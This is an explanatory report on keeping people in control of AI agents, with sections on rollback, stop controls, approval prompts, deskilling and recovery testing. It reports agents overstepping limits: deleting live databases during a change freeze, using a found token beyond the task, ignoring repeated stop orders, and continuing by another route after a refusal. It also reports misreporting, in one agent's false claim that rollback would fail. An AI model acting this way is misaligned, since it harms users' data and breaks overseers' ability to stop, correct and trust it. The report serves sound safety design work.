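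In many of the incidents, the user had few options between handing over a task and shutting the system down. People often regained control only by acting outside the product. When an Alexa speaker in Germany began playing loud music at 2 am, its owner couldn't stop it from his phone. Neighbours called the police, who went into the apartment and unplugged it.

### Setting limits in advance

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

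A language model sometimes acts against an instruction such as "change nothing", because the rest of its input also affects what it does. If the model's login has no permission to delete live data, the model can't use that login to delete it, however it interprets its instructions. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company was separating development databases from live ones automatically.

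Blocking particular commands is weak protection, because an agent may be able to do the same thing with a different command. If a product blocks the usual delete command, for example, a line of Python may still delete the file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports in which agents misused files. In 77 of them, the agent could use its general command line to get around rules that covered only its built-in tools. A limit enforced by the file system or the database applies whichever command the agent uses.

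Limits also fail when an agent inherits someone else's permissions. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service in mainland China went down, reportedly for 13 hours. Gizmodo, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but this time it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

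Amazon disputes the story. It blames a misconfigured role, says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and says the outage affected only one cost-tracking service in one region. In both versions, the permissions were too broad. An agent should have its own account with only the permissions its task needs, and the engineer who started it shouldn't count as an independent reviewer of its work. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

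### Stopping an agent in time

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails she could archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to replace earlier text in the conversation with a shorter version, which left out her instruction to wait.

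In a screenshot that Willison described, she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept running commands. She then ran to the computer that hosted it and shut the agent down there. Wang and colleagues report that she irreversibly lost more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete them. One comment in the agent's commands refers to trashing messages, and people can usually recover trashed messages for a while.

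Yue's orders to stop went through the same chat as her other messages. A real stop control acts on the software that runs the agent. It ends running commands, cancels waiting ones and revokes the agent's logins, without the model having to read anything. It also has to work wherever the user is, including from a phone.

A speed limit makes a stop control more useful, because

damage before the stop = harmful actions per minute × minutes to notice and stop

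If an agent deletes 60 emails a minute and the user needs four minutes to stop it, 240 emails are gone. With a limit of five deletions a minute, the user loses 20. Stopping an agent halfway through a change can also do damage. Databases avoid this with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. An agent's software can likewise finish or cancel the current group of changes before it halts.

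Some actions finish too quickly for a person to stop them. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes such a case at his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the company's main database and the backups stored with it.

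The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers came to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that narrower tokens existed, but the setup process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

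Anyone who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used Railway's interface for programs, which deleted the volume immediately. On 1 May Railway (2026) announced that this interface now also waits 48 hours. That gives most people enough time to notice a deletion, understand it and act, which nobody can do within nine seconds.

### Who repairs an agent's mistakes

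Ordinary coding sessions rarely go this badly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from developers who had made their logs public. A language model found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

In 90.5% of the episodes, the only cost was the developer's effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. The logs show a repair in only 1,504 episodes:

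| Who made the repair | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, after the developer objected | 1,376 | 91.5% |
| The developer, who took over | 83 | 5.5% |
| The agent, unprompted | 45 | 3.0% |

Developers took over most often, in 13.3% of repairs, when the agent had done more than they asked, for instance by treating a question as permission to edit code. Tang and colleagues think this is because clicking an undo button is easier than telling the agent in a message what to roll back. If they are right, a convenient undo button makes people more likely to take over.

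The share of unprompted repairs is low partly because the study counted an episode only if a developer objected. Takeovers are probably undercounted too, because a developer who fixes the code without mentioning it leaves no trace in the chat. The figure of 11 is also uncertain, because the language model's ratings of damage matched those of experts only 64% of the time.

Of those 11 episodes, five affected systems outside the project and four affected the project's shared state, such as its releases or saved history. Only one was confined to the code. In one case an agent finalised a release without confirmation, and in another an agent rewrote the project's history and deleted unsaved work.

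The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describe much worse outcomes. Where the outcome was known, 40% of users permanently lost some or all of the affected data, 29% recovered it with considerable effort, and 31% did so easily. People are much more likely to post about disasters than about small annoyances, so these figures don't contradict the session logs.

### How undo is built

Version control software such as Git, which stores successive versions of a project's files, already gives programmers a good way to undo changes. It can restore only what someone has saved to it, so it doesn't cover recent unsaved work, a live database or files elsewhere on the computer. In 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, the harm reached outside the project. An agent with full access can also rewrite the saved history. A team can prevent this by keeping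 a copy on a server where the agent can add versions but not remove any.

A checkpoint can save more, including the database and the conversation with the agent, and the software can create one automatically before each risky step. Replit had such a feature when its agent deleted Lemkin's data. The agent told him a rollback wouldn't work. He believed it at first but later recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that included database changes. The product itself should therefore show which checkpoints exist and what each would restore, so that users don't have to ask the agent.

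Restoring only the files can leave an agent working as if its discarded changes were still there. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's working context along with its environment. The system also keeps information from the failed attempt, which should make the agent less likely to repeat the failure.

In a trial run, the agent works on a copy, or a command lists the changes it would make without making them. The copy needs separate logins as well as separate data. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, but the token it found gave it access to the live one.

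Delayed commitment means the system accepts an action but carries it out later, as Railway now does with deletions. The delay helps only if someone learns of the action before it ends. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed quickly, but a company closed at weekends might not notice in time unless the system messages someone on duty.

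Backups let people recover when everything else fails, as long as the agent can't reach them. That means keeping them in a different location, under an account whose password isn't stored anywhere the agent can read.

When an action affects the outside world, the system may need a compensating action, a new action that offsets the original, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) traces current designs for agents to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A Saga splits a long job into steps and gives each step its own compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. This does not quite restore the original state, because a customer who gets a refund has still seen the charge.

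### A price change, step by step

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to put up the prices of 500 products and tell its 3,000 customers.

| Step | How to undo it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit the pricing code, without publishing it | Return to the previous version | Nothing |
| 2. Try the new prices on a copy of the database | Delete the copy | Nothing |
| 3. Change the 500 live prices | Put back a saved list of old prices | Orders placed at the wrong prices |
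| 4. Charge subscribers the new price | Refund the difference | Annoyed customers and possibly bank fees |
| 5. Email the customers | Send a correction | People have read the first email |
| 6. Delete the old price list | Restore it within 48 hours | Nothing if someone acts in time, otherwise a permanent loss |

A misplaced decimal point in step 3 sets the price of a 20.00 product to 2.00. The programmer notices after half an hour. The shop takes 40 orders an hour, so about 20 come in while the price is wrong.

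Restoring the whole database from a checkpoint would fix the prices but erase those 20 orders, which customers have already paid for. It is better to restore only the 500 old prices and let a person decide what to do about each order. Rolling back a live system can destroy good work done since the checkpoint, so the agent should save each old value before changing it.

The agent can do steps 1 and 2 without asking. It could start step 3 with ten products and wait for someone to check them on the live site. That check would probably have exposed the decimal point error after a few minutes. Steps 4 and 5 need a person's approval because nobody can fully undo them. The email can also wait in an outbox for an hour with almost no harm to the shop. Nobody needs the old price list deleted today, so step 6 can wait until the new prices have worked for a few weeks.

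### Tests of rollback tools

Researchers have built few rollback tools for agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for undoing effects on outside systems were even rarer.

Zhong and colleagues built and tested YoloFS, which keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots and shows the agent what each command did to the files, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. In eight of 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, but the changes were still waiting for the user's approval. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but interrupted the user less often with it.

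This is encouraging, though 11 tasks is a small test. A user might also accept the three harmful changes, since they looked reasonable to the agent. YoloFS protects only files, so if an agent sends a password to a stranger, restoring a snapshot can't undo that.

Changes to outside systems are harder to undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery tools, including Planarian, which takes a snapshot of local files and records a compensating action for each remote change. For remote changes, this works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. With every tool compared, someone or something still has to establish which effects have already reached other services.

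A rollback can cause new errors. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and then crashes, and the programmer restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent has no record of paying, so it may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) examined 12 widely used frameworks for building agents and found that none guaranteed an outside action would happen exactly once. A log of outside actions, stored where a rollback can't erase it, lets the software check whether it has already taken an action before repeating it.

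### Approval prompts

Many coding agents ask permission before they act, but people still need a way to undo those actions because they don't always read the requests carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than developers who knew of none.

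The survey relies on volunteers describing their own habits. "At least one type" of action could also be fairly harmless, such as reading a project file, so the 61% doesn't mean that most careful developers allow deletions without checking them. But it does suggest that developers who are careful with code aren't always careful with commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than growing trust.

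Even a careful reader may not learn enough from the prompt. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an ordinary build command in a project that contains a malicious component. The prompt shows a harmless-looking command, but when the command runs, the component reads the user's private keys.

Reducing the number of prompts gives people more time for each one. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and a developer is willing to spend 20 minutes on them, each request gets six seconds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code needed 84% fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, an enclosed area that limits what its commands can reach. The same reduction would leave 32 requests, with about 37 seconds for each. But the sandbox has to fit the work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which it didn't,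 often because it blocked legitimate commands. Repeated offers to run those commands outside the sandbox led users to switch it off.

The remaining prompts should be about actions that are hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from the action, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation if not. *POLAR* works out the recovery steps beforehand so that the user can inspect them before approving. For the shop's email, a prompt might read:

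```
Send "New prices from Monday" to 3,000 customers?
If approved now, it leaves at 15:00. You can cancel until then.
After that it can't be recalled, only corrected by a second email.
Live prices match your list: 500 of 500 (checked by software)
```

A refusal should also stop the agent from doing the same thing another way. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. If the shopkeeper refuses to send the email, the software should block all messages to customers, whichever command the agent tries next, until someone lifts the block.

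## Can people still do the work when the assistant is gone?

After someone stops an agent and restores a checkpoint, there is still work left to do. If the agent is down or no longer trustworthy, people have to do that work without the agent. They need the skill to do it, and records, displays and procedures that still work.

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with an assistant. Bainbridge predicted it for process operators in 1983. Researchers have only recently begun to measure it in people who use AI, and some of the best evidence comes from studies of bowel examinations.

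### Three studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced the spot-marking AI software mentioned earlier. The date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so the same 19 experienced endoscopists, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies, continued to do some examinations without it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations in the three months after.

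Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), but something other than AI may have caused it. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme, which left the centres free to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations that qualified for the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thought the extra workload might be responsible. But the endoscopists had also stopped doing screening examinations, so they may not have been much busier overall.

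A change in the patients seems at least as likely an explanation. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study had no data on how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI multiplied the detection rate by 1.21. If the patients and the endoscopists' skill had stayed the same, the unassisted rate of 28.4% before the change should have risen to about 34% with AI. The rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the earlier rate without it. If the endoscopists had only come to rely on the software, they should still have done well with it switched on, so something else had probably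 changed too.

A prospective trial in Norway found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, for 5,013 examinations in total. The seven less experienced ones found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, their detection rate was about the same after AI as before. The six experienced endoscopists' rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant differences.

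*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. The study analysed 4,712 patients over three years and found no decline in the rooms without AI.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less so | Novices excluded |
| When they worked unassisted | On days when the AI was off | After the AI had gone | In rooms without AI |
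| Period | About 6 months | Over 3 years | 3 years |
| What counted as a find | Adenoma or cancer | Polyp of at least 5 mm | Adenoma |
| Unassisted detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 29.7% before, 30.0% after | Did not decline |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once the AI is gone. People who use AI on some days might search less actively on the others. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was on. However, the Japanese hospital also mixed assisted and unassisted work, and detection there did not decline, though three years of ordinary learning could have hidden an early dip.

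The outcome measure could also matter. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. Any loss was therefore probably in smaller or less dangerous growths, and the Norwegian trial didn't count polyps under 5 mm.

The Norwegian data also don't rule out a real loss of skill. The experienced endoscopists found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Even so, the confidence interval for this group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group was also still learning, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so normal improvement could have offset some deskilling.

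These studies make a large, general loss of skill unlikely. They don't rule out a smaller loss or a lapse in attention among people who switch between assisted and unassisted work. An organisation that wants to know whether its own staff are affected has to measure their unassisted work, as Sánchez proposes, because their assisted results won't show it.

### Programmers who learn with an assistant

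The endoscopists had learned to search a bowel before they used AI, but programmers now often have an AI assistant from the first time they use a new tool. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Anthropic that tested how this affects learning. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several activities at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

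The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the others about 65%. (The paper reports the gap as 17%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is 15%.) The AI group was also not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it's less certain than the overall result. But debugging is the skill a programmer needs most when an agent has left something broken.

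Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
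| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. Asking for explanations may well protect learning, but this comparison doesn't establish that. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who ask about concepts may simply be more curious or more capable.

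The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. A later experiment by a different team included a delayed test. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave students three small programming problems in the language C, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and analysed the results of 55 of them. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems and the others 69%. On questions about the work, without access to their code, the order reversed:

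| Recall score | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 41% | 53% |
| After 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

Both groups forgot very little in two days, so the students with ChatGPT had mostly learned less to begin with. The questions covered details of their own solutions as well as general programming. Students with ChatGPT regarded 45% of the code they submitted as their own work, compared with 81% in the other group. People who submit such code may be almost as unfamiliar with it as a stranger would be when they later have to repair it.

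Other experiments have had mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI help available only in the second. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so part of that gap may have existed beforehand. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which help improved immediate results with no detectable loss afterwards, and it warns that none of these short studies establishes a lasting loss of skill.

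### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as a decline in abilities that a clinician already had. The students in Bergh and Vassar's experiment, by contrast, never learned the material properly. A refresher course may be enough for someone who is out of practice, but not for someone who never learned the skill. The crew of Air France flight 447 had no training in hand-flying at high altitude, so regular practice of what they already knew wouldn't have filled the gap.

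*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* raises this concern about sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. Trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never become good enough to recognise its mistakes. The paper acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers.

Learning with AI doesn't always have this effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six endoscopists and reported better results for those trained with AI. Six people is far too few to settle the question, but the less experienced endoscopists in Norway didn't get worse either.

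The difference may be how much of the task the assistant does. Colonoscopy software marks a spot, but the endoscopist still has to steer the camera, inspect the growth and decide what to do. The chat assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial could complete the exercise. If this is right, coding agents should interfere with learning more than the chat assistant did, because their users don't have to write detailed questions. Shen and Tamkin expect this too, but they did not test it.

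### What airline pilots forget

Aviation researchers have studied the problem for longer, and their results suggest that different skills fade at different rates. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised.

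The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a mental picture of where they are and keep updating it, and that this was where the more worrying problems appeared. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on also tended to do worse on these tasks. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that how people supervise an assistant affects what they remember.

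Manual skills can fade as well. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach to landing. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed all of them below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate, though they believed they were still highly skilled. Because the pilots were tested only once, we can't tell how well they used to fly, but the results show that people can misjudge their own readiness.

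A programmer who can still write a correct loop may have lost the habit of tracing a fault through a large system. A practice session that only covers writing code would not address this.

### When hospital records disappear

Electronic records are not AI, but hospitals that lose access to them offer the clearest evidence of what happens when people have to work without a system they use all day. Even a skilled doctor can be unable to treat a patient safely without knowing the patient's allergies or test results.

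In a 2018 study, Ethan Larsen and colleagues searched 80,381 safety incident reports and found 76 that explicitly involved record-system downtime. Almost half concerned laboratory tests. In 46% of the 76 reports, the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff hadn't followed it, and staff had carried it out successfully in only 28%. People file such reports when something goes wrong, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the procedures work. In a second study, at two hospitals, Larsen and colleagues found that laboratory results took 62% longer during downtime, though the paper records were incomplete.

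Patients don't always suffer serious harm. Andrew Harrison and colleagues found in 2019 that operations during downtime lasted about 10% longer, with no clear difference in deaths within 30 days. Longer outages seem more dangerous. Hannah Neprash and colleagues studied US hospitals hit by ransomware, which can disable computers for weeks. During the attacks, about four in 100 older patients on the government's Medicare insurance died during their hospital stay, compared with about three in 100 normally. Missing records can't account for all of that increase, because ransomware can disable much more than records.

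On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled all non-urgent procedures and appointments for the day. In England, many family doctors lost access to patient records and went back to paper and handwritten prescriptions. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption in the networks of 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. More than half of the affected services returned within six hours. The study didn't measure harm to patients, and CrowdStrike rejected it because the researchers hadn't checked which networks used its software.

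### When developers lost ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered a halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment, comparing the public work of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries.

The researchers' first analysis of Italy's ChatGPT block, covering more than 8,000 people, found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Their later analysis, covering more than 36,000 people, found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The change between versions is a good reason not to rely heavily on either. Many Italians also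 got around the block, so some of the programmers never lost access.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, report that AI's productivity gains are generally smaller in natural experiments than the 20–60% in controlled trials. This suggests that losing an assistant may cost a working team less than those trials imply. But ChatGPT had existed for only four months when Italy blocked it, which gave people little time to lose skills, and it answered questions in a chat window. A team whose agents have written most of its code since then would probably struggle more, and the Italian data can't show how much.

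### Backups that don't fail with the assistant

An independent display shows essential readings without using the computer that might fail. Airliners carry a small standby instrument with its own power supply, which shows speed, height and whether the wings are level. Since the 1990s, the US nuclear regulator has required plants with computer-based safety systems to also have control room displays and manual controls that are independent of those systems and use different technology.

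Some arithmetic shows why independence matters so much. Suppose the main display fails on one day in 1,000 and the backup on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together on one day in 100,000. But if one main failure in ten has a cause that also disables the backup, such as a shared power supply, the chance of losing both on a given day is

0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

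or about one day in 9,000. That is 11 times as often, and making the backup more reliable would barely help.

CrowdStrike's update was a shared cause of this kind, because a backup computer with the same security software would have crashed along with the main one. Technicians had to repair many computers by hand, and encrypted ones needed a recovery key. Some companies had stored those keys on servers that had also crashed.

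Hospitals keep a read-only copy of their records, often on a dedicated computer on each ward with a printer and emergency power. Staff can look up medicines and allergies but can't change anything, so their edits can't make the copy differ from the original. The copy can still be out of date. Suppose it refreshes every 15 minutes, most recently at 10:00. A nurse gives a painkiller at 10:05 and the system crashes at 10:14. A doctor who checks the copy at 10:20 won't see the dose and may order another. The screen should therefore show the time of the last update in large type, and staff should ask what has happened since then.

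A software team needs a copy of its code and documentation outside the agent's service, plus a written list of the commands that build, test and publish the product. If those commands are available only through the agent, the team can't release even a one-line fix without it.

Written procedures also have to allow for slower work. Suppose a laboratory receives 60 test requests an hour and can report 40 on paper. After a six-hour outage, 120 are waiting. If the computers can then handle 80 an hour, the laboratory needs another six hours to catch up, because new requests keep arriving. So a good downtime plan lists work to postpone, such as the appointments Mass General Brigham postponed.

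### Practising without the assistant

Scheduled unassisted work is the most obvious remedy for fading skills, and it need not reduce output much. If a programmer gets twice as much done with an agent, working one day in 20 without it reduces total output by 2.5%. The comparison between long-haul and short-haul pilots supports regular practice, but those pilots weren't randomly assigned to their routes. Some practice may also not be enough. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their unassisted detection rate still fell, though the cause is uncertain.

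People also have to feel free to practise. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists what discourages pilots from flying by hand, including restrictive airline policies and fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes. A programmer whose manager counts completed tasks would have a similar reason to leave the agent on.

Working without an assistant on ordinary days rarely exposes people to the failures that matter most, but a simulator can. If the exercises are predictable, though, people may learn only how to pass them. In a 2013 study, Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots responded well when the emergency came in the form they knew from training, and much less consistently when it came as a surprise. Annemarie Landman and colleagues later found that pilots who had trained with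 varied and unpredictable problems coped better with a surprise than pilots who had trained with predictable ones. The groups were small, but designers could copy the method. For programmers, a colleague could plant a different fault in a copy of the product each month and ask someone to find it without AI.

There is less evidence for drills. US government guidance advises hospitals to hold an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year, which is sensible given how often staff in Larsen's reports lacked a procedure or didn't follow it. No trial shows that drills reduce harm to patients. Hospitals already shut down their record systems for planned upgrades, so they can rehearse during those shutdowns at little extra cost.

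An assistant can also give a hint or ask for the user's own answer first, instead of answering immediately. The best test took place in a Turkish high school, where Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 students mathematics exercises. Some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and was told not to reveal the answer. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the exercises than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam where no one could use AI. Those with the hint version did 127% better on the exercises than students without AI, and about the same on the exam.

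The hints therefore removed the harm without improving what students could do alone. We don't know whether they would help experienced workers keep a skill. Hints also take time, which an operator with an overheating reactor does not have. A designer could have the assistant give hints during training and routine work, and direct answers during a real fault.

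## How can recovery be tested before an assistant is used?

Developers usually judge an assistant by how often it is right and how much people like it. Neither measure shows what happens when it fails. Suppose assistant A gives wrong advice in 2% of cases and its users miss one error in ten. Out of 1,000 cases, 20 contain errors and two end badly. Assistant B is wrong half as often, but its errors are so convincing that users miss half of them. A developer who compared only accuracy would choose B, even though five of its cases end badly.

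User ratings are no better a guide. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues describe two studies for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which people worked through simulated reactor emergencies. The automation either acted only with their consent or acted unless they objected. The second kind made people faster at some tasks and increased their workload in others, but overall they trusted both kinds about equally. Their ratings also depended partly on how much they already trusted machines.

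Safety benchmarks for AI agents test whether an agent does things like obey a harmful instruction or misuse a tool. Wang and colleagues point out that these benchmarks keep the user's role fixed. The benchmarks therefore can't show whether a user would have known enough to step in, or had a chance to.

To measure recovery, someone has to make the assistant fail while people are using it. We can call this a takeover trial.

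### Choosing the failures

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson classify failures to help researchers set up more realistic experiments. The table applies their classification to a coding agent, with invented examples.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Part of the automation stops working | The agent crashes halfway through an edit |
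| Systemic | The automation works as designed, but with bad data or in conditions its designers didn't plan for | The agent follows outdated documentation and writes code for an old version of a payment service |
| Interaction breakdown | The design hides or misrepresents what the automation is doing | The tool switches to a weaker model without telling the user |
| Human or organisational slip | Someone misunderstands or misuses the automation, often because of poor training or a heavy workload | A programmer believes the agent is connected to a test database, but it is connected to the live one |

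Skraaning and Jamieson thought that experiments relied too heavily on elementary failures, in which a function disappears for no apparent reason. Kanaan and Donmez checked this against 164 studies of automated driving and found that most of the failures they could classify were instead interaction breakdowns, in which the car entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two studies used a systemic failure, such as bad sensor data, even though such data played a part in both 737 MAX crashes.

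Other researchers would classify failures differently. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose four classes based on how people and automation interact. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants to include whole teams of people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, sees benefits in several definitions and thinks the classification could help testers find hazards.

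A more serious weakness is that nobody has yet shown that people respond differently to each kind of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson acknowledge this and are studying systemic failures in a nuclear simulator. For now, the classification is most useful as a checklist. For example, a tester who has planned three crashes and a power cut can use it to see that all four failures are easy to notice.

The timing of failures matters too. In most laboratory studies the assistant fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect a failure. At work, failures often follow a pattern. For example, a coding agent may be reliable except with one old part of the program, and experienced users learn to check its work there. A trial with random failures would not measure the benefit of that knowledge. It is fairest to base the failures in a trial on records of what has gone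 wrong with similar assistants and under what conditions.

### Running the trial

Suppose a company wants to know whether programmers can recover when the shop's agent stores prices for too long. The trial could go like this:

1. The testers define the failure, the safe state and the deadline. Here the agent's code passes every test but will show old prices after the next hourly change. The safe state is a page with correct prices and no side effects on other programs.
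2. They recruit people like the future users and assign them at random to groups. One group has the agent with its current display, another has it with a new display, and a third does the same job without the agent.
3. The agent works properly for long enough that people get used to relying on it.
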